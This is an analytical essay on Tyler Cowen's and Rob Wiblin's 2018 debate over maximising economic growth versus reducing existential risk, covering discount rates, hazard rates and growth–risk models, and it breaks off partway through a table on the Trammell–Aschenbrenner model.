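# Tyler Cowen and Rob Wiblin on Economic Growth and Existential Risk (2018)

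## What is Cowen's case for putting economic growth first?

The economist Tyler Cowen and the researcher Rob Wiblin agree that people living centuries from now matter as much as people alive today. Cowen concludes that societies should make their economies grow as fast as they can sustain. Wiblin would first make sure that civilisation survives.

They recorded their argument on 21 September 2018, a few weeks before Stripe Press was due to publish Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution. He normally asks the questions on his own podcast, but he was the guest for Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*. Wiblin was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its podcast released the same conversation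 on 17 October as episode 45, 80,000 Hours' *Tyler Cowen's case for maximising econ growth, stabilising civilization & thinking long-term* (2018).

Wiblin belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a main moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. They therefore worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse or lock-in that permanently destroys most of humanity's future value. Cowen shares their concern for the future, and he wrote the book partly to persuade them that they had neglected growth.

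80,000 Hours condensed Cowen's position into three claims: the top moral priority is to preserve and improve humanity's long-term future, the way to do so is to maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, and human rights and general principles limit how anyone may go about it. Cowen considers growth sustainable if a civilisation can keep it up without collapsing. To sum up the book, Wiblin chose a passage with three questions: how to boost growth, how to make civilisation more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. Cowen agreed that it was the key passage.

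### Compounding and persistence

Cowen starts from a thought experiment by Frank Knight, a University of Chicago economist, who imagined a "Crusonia plant" that grows forever. Cowen likens it to an apple tree whose seeds grow into more trees, which drop more seeds. Anyone who cared about the future would find such a plant enormously valuable, and Cowen thinks a well-functioning modern economy is the nearest real thing to it.

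Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at rate *g* for *t* years multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Over a hundred years, 1 per cent annual growth multiplies output by 2.7, and 2 per cent multiplies it by 7.2. If two economies start equally rich, the faster one therefore ends the century about 2.7 times as rich as the slower one, although the difference is barely noticeable after the first year. In *Why economic growth should be a priority for policymakers*, Cowen (2020) wrote that if the United States had grown one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He also pointed to Denmark, which never had an "economic miracle" but became one of the richest countries in the world by growing at about 1.9 per cent a year with few interruptions.

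Compounding only helps if gains last. Cowen thinks they do because growth comes largely from new ideas, and people with good institutions rarely lose an idea once they have it. Wiblin, drawing on his training in econometrics, added that some GDP series appear to have a "unit root", which means that each year's output builds on the previous year's, with no fixed trend to return to. A lucky shock of 1 per cent then leaves every later year 1 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been. If that pattern held indefinitely, Wiblin observed, small changes today could have effects for hundreds of thousands of years.

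That extrapolates a long way from a statistical pattern. In a century or two of data, a shock that takes a thousand years to fade looks much like one that never fades. Cowen mentioned research suggesting that a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps to predict its prosperity now, but geography could produce that result even if no gain persisted. The unit root also supports less than the 2.7-fold example requires. If a reform makes the economy 1 per cent larger and then leaves the growth rate alone, every later year is only 1 per cent richer than it would have been. A factor of 2.7 requires the growth rate to stay a full percentage point higher for a hundred years.

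In the 2019 essay *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen said the book's weakest point was the fear that progress reverts to the mean, so that improvements would be temporary.

### The ancestors who settled for less

Cowen asked Wiblin to imagine that our ancestors a thousand years ago had not cared about us and had accepted a growth rate one percentage point lower. He said we would all now be in extreme poverty, with a life expectancy of something like 40.

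Long-run income estimates do not fit this story. The OECD's *The World Economy*, which presents the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, reports that world income per head rose 13-fold over the past millennium, an average of about a quarter of one per cent a year. Stephen Broadberry's *British economic growth and development* reports that growth in Britain, the first country to industrialise, was slow even during the Industrial Revolution. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) confirms with newer data that growth accelerated late.

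| Place and period | Average growth of output per head, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World, past millennium | 0.26% | OECD, from a 13-fold rise |
| World, 1000–1820 | 0.05% | OECD, from a rise of about 50% |
| Britain, 1086–1700 | 0.13% | *British economic growth and development* |
| Britain, 1700–1870 | 0.48% | *British economic growth and development* |
| World, 1820–2020 | 1.3% | Groningen Growth and Development Centre, from a rise of 1,271% |

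Income per head grew by only 0.26 per cent a year, so if growth had been a percentage point lower, income would have shrunk by about 0.74 per cent a year. After a thousand years, people would have had roughly 1/1,700 of their starting income, which is too little to live on. The claim also fails for total output, which rose nearly 300-fold over the millennium but still grew by only about 0.6 per cent a year.

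Cowen's argument works well enough if growth is assumed to have been one percentage point lower only after 1820. World output per head would then have not quite doubled in two centuries, instead of rising nearly fourteenfold, and people today would be about a seventh as rich as they are. So Cowen is right that slower growth would have left us poor. But growth above 1 per cent a year is only about two hundred years old, and he draws conclusions from it about a much longer future.

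### Ranking societies when some people lose

Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, so few are Pareto improvements, which help at least one person and harm no one. Judging any other policy requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and many economists doubt that this can be done objectively. Kenneth Arrow deepened that doubt by proving his impossibility theorem, which states that, under conditions most people would accept, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society.

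Cowen avoids the problem by comparing societies with very different living standards. If one society's living standard is three to five times another's, he thinks it is plainly better, and he cites the direction of migration as evidence. Life is better in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, for example, and better in Denmark now than it was there in 1930. He infers that the choices that lead to the much richer society are also better, and those are the choices that raise sustainable growth.

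The Cato Institute's review of the book, also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, objects that this assumes all individuals agree on what counts as greater wealth, an agreement Arrow showed to be unavailable. The objection seems weak for large comparisons. Arrow's theorem is about procedures that must handle any pattern of preferences, and preferences between Denmark and Burkina Faso are close to unanimous. The objection is stronger when the options are close, as they are in most actual policy choices, where the large difference appears only after decades of compounding and only if the forecast was right.

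Another gap is that the people who lose from a policy today will mostly be dead when its full benefits arrive, so comparing two generations does not compensate them. Cowen partly concedes this. He described his argument to Wiblin as "a little oddly collectivist", because it judges the whole course of history and pays little attention to who in particular gains.

### Does more wealth mean better lives?

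Within any one country, richer people report being happier than poorer people. Comparisons between countries are less clear. An older literature found that happiness levels off above an average income of roughly $10,000, but Cowen cites later work by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, and by Angus Deaton, that found no such levelling off. He also distrusts the surveys. Kenyans report being about as satisfied with their health as people in much healthier countries, which he takes as a sign that they have adjusted their standards to what they can expect. And he told Wiblin that surveys miss everyone who died for lack of a medicine that a richer world would have invented.

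Wiblin thought the question might still be open. He offered an argument he thought was stronger, that even if extra wealth does not make people happier now, later generations can use the wealth and knowledge to find technologies that do. Cowen immediately accepted this argument.

The happiness research poses a problem for Cowen's case that neither he nor Wiblin raised. Stevenson and Wolfers found that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. The gap in well-being between an economy growing at 2 per cent and one growing at 1 per cent therefore widens by the same small amount each year, even though the gap in output compounds. Cowen seems to see the consequence, since he grants in his 2019 essay that a utilitarian, who counts only welfare, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable.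 His own case rests on pluralism, the view that several things are valuable in themselves. He says wealthier societies also have more creativity, more discovery and kinder workplaces. Including these goods makes the case for growth broader but harder to measure.

### What should grow

Cowen wants to maximise Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household production (such as cooking dinner at home) and environmental goods to GDP as it is now measured. A fourteen-hour working day might raise GDP for a while, but it would do badly on Wealth Plus. In practice he expects the two to move together, and cites a study by Charles Jones and Peter Klenow in which GDP and a broader measure of welfare had a correlation of 0.98 across countries. That is good evidence that rich countries are better places to live, but much weaker evidence about a single policy in a single country, where GDP and welfare can easily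 diverge.

Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this kind of case in a response to the episode, *Be Careful About a Stubborn Attachment to Growth* (2018). He accepted most of Cowen's thesis but argued that nobody can cleanly separate growth from distribution, because prices reflect who has money to spend. In his example, which he called a caricature, a policy means the economy produces one fewer $50 million private jet each year and $30 million more housing. Measured output falls by $20 million, but the housing may be worth more than the jet because people on low and middle incomes value an extra dollar more than the rich do.

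Wealth Plus includes health, leisure, clean air and other benefits that GDP misses, so Cowen's defenders can fairly reply that he never proposed to maximise GDP. That doesn't answer the jet example, however, because Wealth Plus still gives a dollar spent on the jet the same weight as a dollar spent on housing. The housing comes out ahead if its dollars count for more than 1.67 times as much as the jet's. On the logarithmic scale above, that happens when the jet's buyer has more than 1.67 times the income of the people who get the housing. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that high incomes may signal high productivity, in which case spending by the rich could be a sign of growth elsewhere. For Cowen's purposes, it probably matters more whether the jet or the housing does more for output fifty years later, and it could be either.

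### A rule, with rights as its limit

Cowen wants people to treat growth as a rule instead of deciding case by case, because every departure from it leaves people in the distant future far worse off. Wiblin was puzzled, and asked whether someone who judged each act by its consequences would favour growth anyway if it matters so much. Cowen said that might well be so, in which case the rule would change few of that person's decisions.

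Cowen's better argument for putting growth first is based on uncertainty. Stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of other people's days, which affects which children they conceive and therefore the rest of history. Nobody can trace such effects, so Cowen recommends pursuing a goal large enough to stand out above this "froth" and staying modest about how to achieve it. He thinks economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but much less about which ones raise it.

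The rule favours a largely capitalist economy in which government supplies public goods such as environmental protection. Cowen supports redistribution where it helps growth, as programmes against malnutrition do, and opposes it where it harms growth. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth, replying to Cowen, asked why we should oppose redistribution that harms growth. Even growth of under 2 per cent a year would raise American output per head from about $60,000 to $90,000 by 2050. If our grandchildren will be much richer than we are anyway, Kim thought, we could share more now. His question is a good one, and the logarithmic scale makes it harder for Cowen to answer.

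Cowen holds that human rights limit the pursuit of growth. Some acts, such as the torture and slaughter of babies, are wrong even if they would raise growth. He offers no theory of rights beyond the intuition that such acts are horrible, and he calls the idea a placeholder. The 2019 essay describes rights as "absolute", but the book, as quoted in the Cato Institute review, describes them as "nearly absolute". He also leaves open whether people have a right to be helped as well as a right to be left alone.

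Wiblin accepted most of this. He too gives future people full weight, and he thinks it is inconsistent to refuse to add up gains and losses across people in academic discussions when everyone does it in daily life. But he asked why people should work on raising the growth rate when they could work on making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that "sustainable" already covers both, and that growth and stability usually come together. Wiblin was not persuaded. He said that when people ask him whether to work on economic growth or on preventing a nuclear or great-power war, he almost always recommends preventing war, because far fewer people are working on it.

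## What follows if future lives count as much as present ones?

Wiblin's advice to work on preventing war also depends on how much a safer future is worth compared with a richer one, which depends on how much weight future people deserve and how many of them there will be. Cowen and Wiblin agree about the weight but agree much less about the number of people.

### Discounting money and discounting well-being

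Economists routinely discount future money because a dollar today can earn interest, which makes it worth more than a dollar in thirty years. Cowen accepts this, but he objects to discounting people's future well-being in the same way.

The Ramsey formula separates the two. As Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, presents it:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the social discount rate, the lowest riskless return at which a project is worth giving up consumption today. The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which a person's well-being counts for less only because it comes later. If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows at 2 per cent a year, then *r* is 2 per cent. Society still discounts future dollars because they will go to richer people,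 but it gives those people's well-being full weight.

Small differences in δ matter greatly in climate policy. The economist William Nordhaus set it at 1.5 per cent. Nicholas Stern thought pure time preference indefensible and set δ at 0.1 per cent only to allow for the yearly risk of human extinction. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes a wider split between economists who take discount rates from market prices and those who base them on ethics.

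Cowen argued for a δ of zero with the philosopher Derek Parfit in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*, and again, alone, in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007). At 5 per cent a year, one benefit today counts as much as about 131 equal benefits a century from now, or 39 billion in 500 years. Even at 1 per cent, it counts as much as 145 equal benefits in 500 years. Wiblin applied the same reasoning to the past and suggested that Tutankhamun would have mattered more than everyone now alive. Any rate above about 0.7 per cent gives that result.

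People often defend discounting by saying that distant benefits may never arrive. Cowen and Parfit agree that an unlikely benefit should count for less, but that is a discount for risk, and risk does not rise in step with time. Another defence is opportunity cost: money spent on the future could have earned a return elsewhere. They reply that this applies to resources but not to well-being, which cannot be invested to produce more later.

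Cowen also imagines sending a crew of astronauts away at close to the speed of light. Because of relativity, they will have hardly aged when they return, but millions of years will have passed on Earth. With any positive δ, their safe landing is worth almost nothing today, so we need not give them the fuel for it. Cowen thinks this is absurd, and asks how the astronauts differ from anyone else who will be alive then.

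One possible answer is that we know the astronauts and sent them on the trip. Mogensen bases his defence of a positive δ on such relationships. He writes that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, people may favour their children over their grandchildren, and each generation over the next, as kinship grows more distant. Parfit had objected that kinship cannot excuse inflicting grave harm, and that it would justify only a discount rate that declines over time. Mogensen replies that special relationships do affect the morality of harm. He also notes that each person has ties to only some future people, but argues that this matters less for decisions humanity makes as a whole, such as climate policy.

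Mogensen's argument is a reasonable defence of partiality, but it does little to settle this debate, because it is about whom people may favour and Cowen and Wiblin are asking which future is better. Kinship also seems a poor reason for a constant discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, someone living in a thousand years counts about 1/21,000 as much as someone alive today, and someone born a century later counts less than half as much as that. It is hard to believe that kinship fades that much between the fortieth generation and the forty-fourth.

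One can accept a δ of zero without putting growth first. Cowen told Wiblin that he finds it easy to convince philosophers of the zero rate but hard to convince them that growth therefore matters more than redistribution. The philosophers have a point, because the η*g* term remains and supports Kim's argument for sharing more now.

### How long the future is likely to last

Even if nobody discounts future well-being, distant years count for less if civilisation may not reach them. The hazard rate is the probability that civilisation ends in a given year, if it has survived until then. If the rate stays constant at *h*, civilisation will last another 1/*h* years on average, so Stern's 0.1 per cent implies about 1,000 years.

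In a calculation, a hazard rate works like a positive δ. It also keeps the sums finite. Without any discount, a future that never ends has infinite value, and adding to it doesn't change the total. Hammond and his co-authors specify conditions, including eventual extinction, under which adding up everyone's expected well-being without discounting is logically coherent. But unlike δ, a hazard rate is something people can try to lower, and Wiblin wants them to.

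In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Wiblin asked how likely it was that neither humans nor a successor species would exist in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years. Cowen thought the risk over a century was extremely small. He put the risk over a thousand years at 10 per cent or more, but he meant a collapse into poverty and roving violent bands, not the death of every human. Later in the conversation he suggested a scenario in which everything ends in 10,000 years.

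Cowen has been much gloomier elsewhere. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that we have 700 or 800 years "at best". He compared the danger to a Poisson process, in which an unlikely event can happen at any time, and added that the chance presumably rises as weapons of mass destruction get cheaper. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the same figure was off the top of his head and only half serious.

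The table converts these remarks into constant hazard rates. It treats 750 years as an average.

| Estimate | Hazard per year | Average time left | Chance of the end within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, 10,000-year scenario | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 10% |
| Cowen, 10% chance of collapse in 1,000 years | 0.011% | 9,500 years | 10% |
| Stern's allowance for extinction | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 63% |
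| Cowen, 700 to 800 years | 0.13% | 750 years | 74% |

Cowen's two 2018 figures fit together well, although "at least" 10 per cent makes 9,500 years an upper limit. The 750-year figure is less than a tenth of that. He thought a limited nuclear exchange much more likely than a collapse. He put the chance of two countries each using a nuclear weapon against the other within 30 years at "easily" 5 per cent. At a constant rate, that means an 82 per cent chance within a thousand years. For that to fit with a 10 per cent chance of collapse, only about one such exchange in sixteen could cause a collapse. He may well believe that, since he told Wiblin that nobody knows how destabilising a small exchange would be.

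### Is survival worth more when the danger is greater?

Wiblin pointed out that a high risk of extinction has two opposite effects. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, surviving this year is worth less, because something else will probably destroy us before long. But there are probably also more ways to reduce such a large risk. Cowen agreed and didn't pursue the point.

The philosopher David Thorstad works through the same problem in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r* (which here no longer means the discount rate). If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the expected gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

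Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Wiblin's two effects therefore cancel exactly if the same effort removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases. If the same effort instead removes the same number of percentage points, the work is less valuable when risk is high. Reducing the risk from 20 per cent to 19 is worth 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for reducing it from 2 per cent to 1.

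This is awkward for people who think both that extinction is likely and that preventing it matters more than anything else, because in this model even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one more century. Thorstad looks for ways to avoid this conclusion. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is still worth only 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. Even cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century is worth only about 0.56*v*.

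The time of perils hypothesis makes a much bigger difference. This is the idea that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. It goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought our power had outgrown our wisdom. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils.

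| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk brings large gains only if the risk soon falls to a very low level. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

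Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. If new technology is what makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. He also doubts that greater wisdom or unity would be enough. Some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so if one of them united with all the others, it would care about at most twenty times as many people as before. That would help, but he thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger fall in risk. Cowen's forecast is consistent with these doubts, since he told Wiblin that the yearly risk of extinction was not rising at the time but would rise over the next century.

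### A faster future or a safer one

To compare growth with reducing extinction risk, this illustration treats welfare as proportional to output and measures gains in years of civilisation at its normal level of welfare. If civilisation would otherwise last *T* years, cutting the risk of extinction now by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.001*T* years. If growth eventually reaches a plateau, a ceiling on welfare or output, then a reform that brings the plateau forward by one year gains about one year, however long the plateau lasts. A permanent level gain of 1 per cent, which makes every later year 1 per cent richer, is worth 0.01*T* years.

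| Time horizon *T* | Extinction risk cut by 0.1 points | Plateau one year sooner | Permanent 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 years | 0.75 years | 1 year | 7.5 years |
| 9,500 years | 9.5 years | 1 year | 95 years |
| 1 million years | 1,000 years | 1 year | 10,000 years |

Survival is worth more than reaching the plateau sooner once *T* exceeds 1,000 years. It is never worth more than the permanent gain, because both scale with *T* and the permanent gain is ten times as large. The choice between those two depends on which is easier to achieve. Making the whole world 1 per cent richer forever is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

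The time of perils does not change this comparison much. If the perils last two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 8 present centuries, and a permanent 1 per cent gain is worth 6.4. If risk stayed at 20 per cent forever, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.04. A safer long-run future therefore makes both projects about 160 times as valuable. The time of perils is a strong reason to put survival ahead of projects whose benefits fade, but not ahead of growth whose benefits are permanent.

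Welfare may not be proportional to output, though. On the logarithmic scale from the happiness research, someone whose income is twenty times the level at which life is barely worth living gets only about 0.33 per cent more welfare from 1 per cent more income. That cuts the permanent gain to about a third of its value in the table but leaves the value of survival unchanged.

The bigger problem is that the same reform can bring a permanent or a temporary gain, depending on whether growth eventually stops. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year and receives a 1 per cent boost is about six months ahead of where it would have been. If growth never stops, every later year is 1 per cent richer, but if the economy reaches a ceiling, it gets there six months early and the advantage then disappears. Cowen's case against Wiblin therefore depends heavily on whether growth will plateau.

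### Space and the plateau

Wiblin expected welfare to level off once humanity had taken all the matter it could reach and found the best use for it. Cowen replied, "I think the world will end before that happens." He doubted that humans would ever leave the galaxy, or perhaps even the solar system. He said that war keeps recurring and that the power to manipulate energy also produces powerful weapons, which eventually spread widely.

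Wiblin replied that almost everything of value must then be out of reach, since the accessible universe has about 5 × 10²² stars. He thought self-replicating probes carrying intelligent machines could travel where humans could not. Cowen answered that we see no such probes from anyone else, which made him more pessimistic. He would vote for more spending on space, but he thought space was overrated and saw plenty of room in the oceans, the deserts and the sky.

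Whether the world is likely to end before growth plateaus depends on which of Cowen's horizons one uses. Over 750 years, 1 per cent annual growth multiplies output by about 1,700, which is at least imaginable. Over 10,000 years, it multiplies output by about 10⁴³, or roughly 3 × 10²⁰ times today's world output for each of Wiblin's stars. Some of that growth could come from better ideas instead of more matter, but growth seems very likely to hit a ceiling well before then. Settling space would not remove that ceiling. Wiblin pointed out that a civilisation expanding in all directions grows with the cube of time. Its annual growth would therefore fall to 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand.

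Some of Cowen's other predictions imply a much lower ceiling. He thought technology could make life "twice as good and quite a bit longer", but not a hundred times better. He also expected population to stabilise and then decline slightly, and suggested an average of 10 billion people. Together, these predictions would cap total welfare at about two and a half times its 2018 level. He did say that once technology could make people happier directly, the aim would be to have more people, and that he saw no obvious limit to that. Perhaps he expects population to rise again later. If not, he has predicted a plateau, and over his own 10,000-year horizon Wiblin's priority comes out almost ten times as valuable as Cowen's in the comparison above.

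### Horizons that are too long or too short

Cowen more or less accepts this. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a later talk, he said that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and that his argument works best on more modest ones. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the time horizon must be neither too long nor too short, and that if it is too long, people care only about safety.

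The lower limit is fairly easy to meet. In his 2007 article, Cowen calculated that an economy growing one percentage point faster than another takes about 110 years to become three times as rich, so he does not need millions of years for growth to matter. Assuming a plateau and the figures above, the upper limit is about 1,000 years. His estimate of 700 or 800 years falls within these limits, but his 10,000-year scenario exceeds the upper one.

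He also can't choose the most likely horizon, because in an expected-value calculation a small chance of a very long future counts for a lot. A 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 million years adds a million years to the average. Wiblin made a similar point when he asked whether people should focus on the scenario in which humanity leaves the galaxy, even if it is improbable.

Cowen is wary of such reasoning, including his own. Pascal's Wager is the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Cowen said that if sustained growth has almost infinite value but only a 1 per cent chance of happening, he may be offering a new version of the wager. The objection seems to weaken Wiblin's position more than Cowen's. If we refuse to let very small chances of an enormous future decide the matter, we look less far ahead and growth looks better. But the 10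 per cent chance of a long future that Wiblin mentioned is too large for the objection to apply.

Cowen thought that if his book was wrong, the most likely reason was that history is cyclical, with long declines after periods of progress, as many ancient Greeks believed. He said there was "a pretty good chance" of this. Elsewhere he supposed a 37 per cent chance of decline and a 63 per cent chance of progress, and argued that progress would still dominate the expected value. But he conceded that if the end is close, nobody can use the long run to decide what is better, which leaves only "a kind of brute deontology", or plain rules about right and wrong.

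Cycles of collapse and recovery weaken the case for growth in particular, because a collapse can wipe out the gains from growth without ending the species. Suppose civilisation collapses after 750 years on average, but people recover each time and the species lasts 100,000 years. A "permanent" 1 per cent gain made today would then be worth about 7.5 years. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth up to 100 years, or somewhat less if life is poor for long stretches after each collapse.

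## Does faster growth make civilisation safer or more dangerous?

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Wiblin asked why growth should come before survival, a question that treats the two as separate projects. Cowen answered that growth usually makes the future both richer and safer.

Cowen's main example was defence: "If your society stays poor, someone will take you over." Many past societies also collapsed because they grew too little to cope with drought or failing agriculture. When Wiblin asked whether this still applied, Cowen said he thought that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would collapse, be conquered or lose their freedom. Debt would also leave the United States less money for science, including any effort to stop an asteroid.

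Cowen worked on *Stubborn Attachments* for about 20 years, and early drafts included much more about existential risk. He began cutting that material when the judge Richard Posner published one of the first books on the subject. He still agreed with most of what Posner and the effective altruists had written, but thought people underrated growth at the margin. This is an argument from neglectedness, which Wiblin also uses, but to reach the opposite conclusion.

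### Enough growth, or as much as possible?

Wiblin agreed that stagnation in the United States would be very bad, because people accept setbacks more readily when they expect life to improve. But he thought this was a reason to have enough growth, and that raising growth from 4 to 8 per cent would not necessarily make a country more stable. Cowen replied that America was growing at only 2.7 per cent during a strong recovery, so it was nowhere near growing dangerously fast. That is a reasonable answer about America in 2018, but it doesn't show that the fastest sustainable growth is also the safest.

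Wiblin also pointed out that people already earn wages and profits for producing growth, so someone who wants to protect civilisation can probably add more elsewhere. Cowen answered that too many people settle for doing well enough, as he had argued in his book *The Complacent Class*. He may be right, but people do far less about existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing it in 2020, or roughly a millionth of world output. They think this leaves out a lot, such as regulation and work with several aims. Even if the true figure were a hundred times as large, it would be only about a hundredth of one per cent of world output.

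Cowen had a better reply to Wiblin's advice to work on preventing war. He called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue" and said he would definitely recommend working on them. But he didn't know what that meant in practice for someone outside government, and he wasn't sure that disarmament was the answer. Most people, by contrast, can do something to raise growth. Cowen said he would be keen to support good ideas for reducing nuclear risk through Emergent Ventures, his new grant programme.

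Cowen's doubt is fair, because a neglected problem is a good choice only if one more person can help. But the shortage of good ideas could be a result of neglect, and if so, looking for them is useful.

Wiblin's hardest case was the Soviet Union, which industrialised quickly under Stalin and then built nuclear weapons. Cowen thought Soviet growth was "obviously a huge plus", because the Soviets stopped the Nazis and because ordinary people, including his father-in-law, lived better. Wiblin replied that this was easy to say afterwards, but that in 1949 nobody knew whether the nuclear standoff would end in war, and a world with one nuclear power might have looked safer. Cowen pointed out that the only two nuclear attacks in history happened when only one country had the bomb. He also conceded that the strategists who expected another nuclear war soon after 1945 may have been right about the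 danger, and that the world may have just been lucky.

That concession helps Wiblin, because if the world survived partly by luck, the good outcome is weak evidence of whether the growth was worth the risk. The case also shows that it matters who is growing, since the factories that defeated Germany also helped to create a second nuclear power.

### Technology and the institutions that control it

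Wiblin summed up his worry with a line from the biologist E. O. Wilson: "We have paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology." He feared that growth mostly improves the technology, and he wanted the emotions and institutions to catch up.

Cowen thought institutions were improving faster than technology. China and India had grown mainly by managing companies better and using technology that already existed. He guessed that new technology accounted for about one percentage point of world growth of more than 4 per cent, and better management and institutions for most of the rest.

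Even if his guess is right, it doesn't answer Wilson's argument. In catch-up growth, poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use, but the most dangerous inventions are likely to appear at the technological frontier. Running a factory in China more efficiently, for example, doesn't help anyone control a new kind of weapon. Catch-up growth may even add to the danger by giving more countries the means to build existing weapons, as it did in the Soviet Union.

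Cowen worried most about destructive power becoming cheap and portable. He had once asked friends how long it would take for someone to destroy a city if anyone could do it by willing it for five minutes. He didn't know the answer, but thought nobody should be optimistic. He was somewhat reassured that terrorists do less damage than they already could.

Wiblin asked whether a world government could prevent such disasters. Cowen thought that trying to create one would cause conflict, since even the European Union struggles to stay together. Wiblin then suggested that China and the United States could jointly control access only to technologies that might cause extinction. Cowen replied that countries already cooperate a good deal over nuclear weapons, such as when they worked together to secure loose weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. He agreed that they could do better, but doubted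 that a movement based on fear would persuade voters, who tend to respond to frightening messages with denial.

His examples are encouraging, but they involve weapons that few states can make. He was much less hopeful about controlling genetic engineering, where he expected parents to get around any rules by going abroad or using black markets. Cheap weapons would probably be at least as hard to control.

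Cowen did not think stopping growth was a realistic way to avoid catastrophe, saying "We can't just slam the brakes on the car." Even if people knew the world would end in nuclear war unless they lived like Tolkien's hobbits, he argued, only brutal totalitarians could impose such a society, and the attempt might make the war happen sooner. He preferred to make nuclear weapons and their warning systems safer.

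### Less time in danger

Wiblin suggested that perhaps Cowen did want to reduce the risk of catastrophe but thought faster growth was the best way to do it, and Cowen agreed. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built an economic model that supported this view. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published the abstract in *Existential risk and growth* (2019). Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised the project, co-authored later versions of the paper. When the latest appeared in December 2025, Cowen called it "self-recommending" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

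The 2024 version begins with a hazard rate *h* that depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance that civilisation never destroys itself is e^(−*X*). If *s* is the speed at which technology advances, then:

*X* = ∫ [*h*(*A*) / *s*(*A*)] d*A*

Dividing by *s* captures the main idea that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and lasts 50 years. The total risk is about 5 per cent, but falls to about 2.5 per cent if progress is twice as fast. The yearly risk may still rise at first, because more dangerous technologies also arrive sooner.

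Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, because it comes from remaining in a given state of technology. If state risk is the only kind, stopping growth is the worst choice, since any constant risk above zero eventually makes catastrophe certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

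Faster progress improves the chance of long-term survival only if advanced technology eventually brings the hazard close to zero. Otherwise *X* is infinite, and catastrophe is certain however fast progress is. This first part of the model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall.

### Paying for safety

The second part supplies a reason: richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Society could consume everything its technology allows, *A*, but it chooses to consume only a share *x* and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is:

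*h* = *kA*^α *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where *k* is a constant, α measures how much technology raises the risk and β how much sacrifice lowers it. Because β is larger than α, a society can reduce the risk by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further gains on safety. Without that assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

A planner chooses *x* to maximise expected welfare. While people are poor, they have more urgent uses for their money, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner starts spending on safety. If the planner spends enough, the hazard rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution. A hazard that rises and then falls would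 explain why humanity might be living through a time of perils.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on η, the Ramsey formula's measure of how quickly extra money loses value.

| Value of η | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a level above zero | None |
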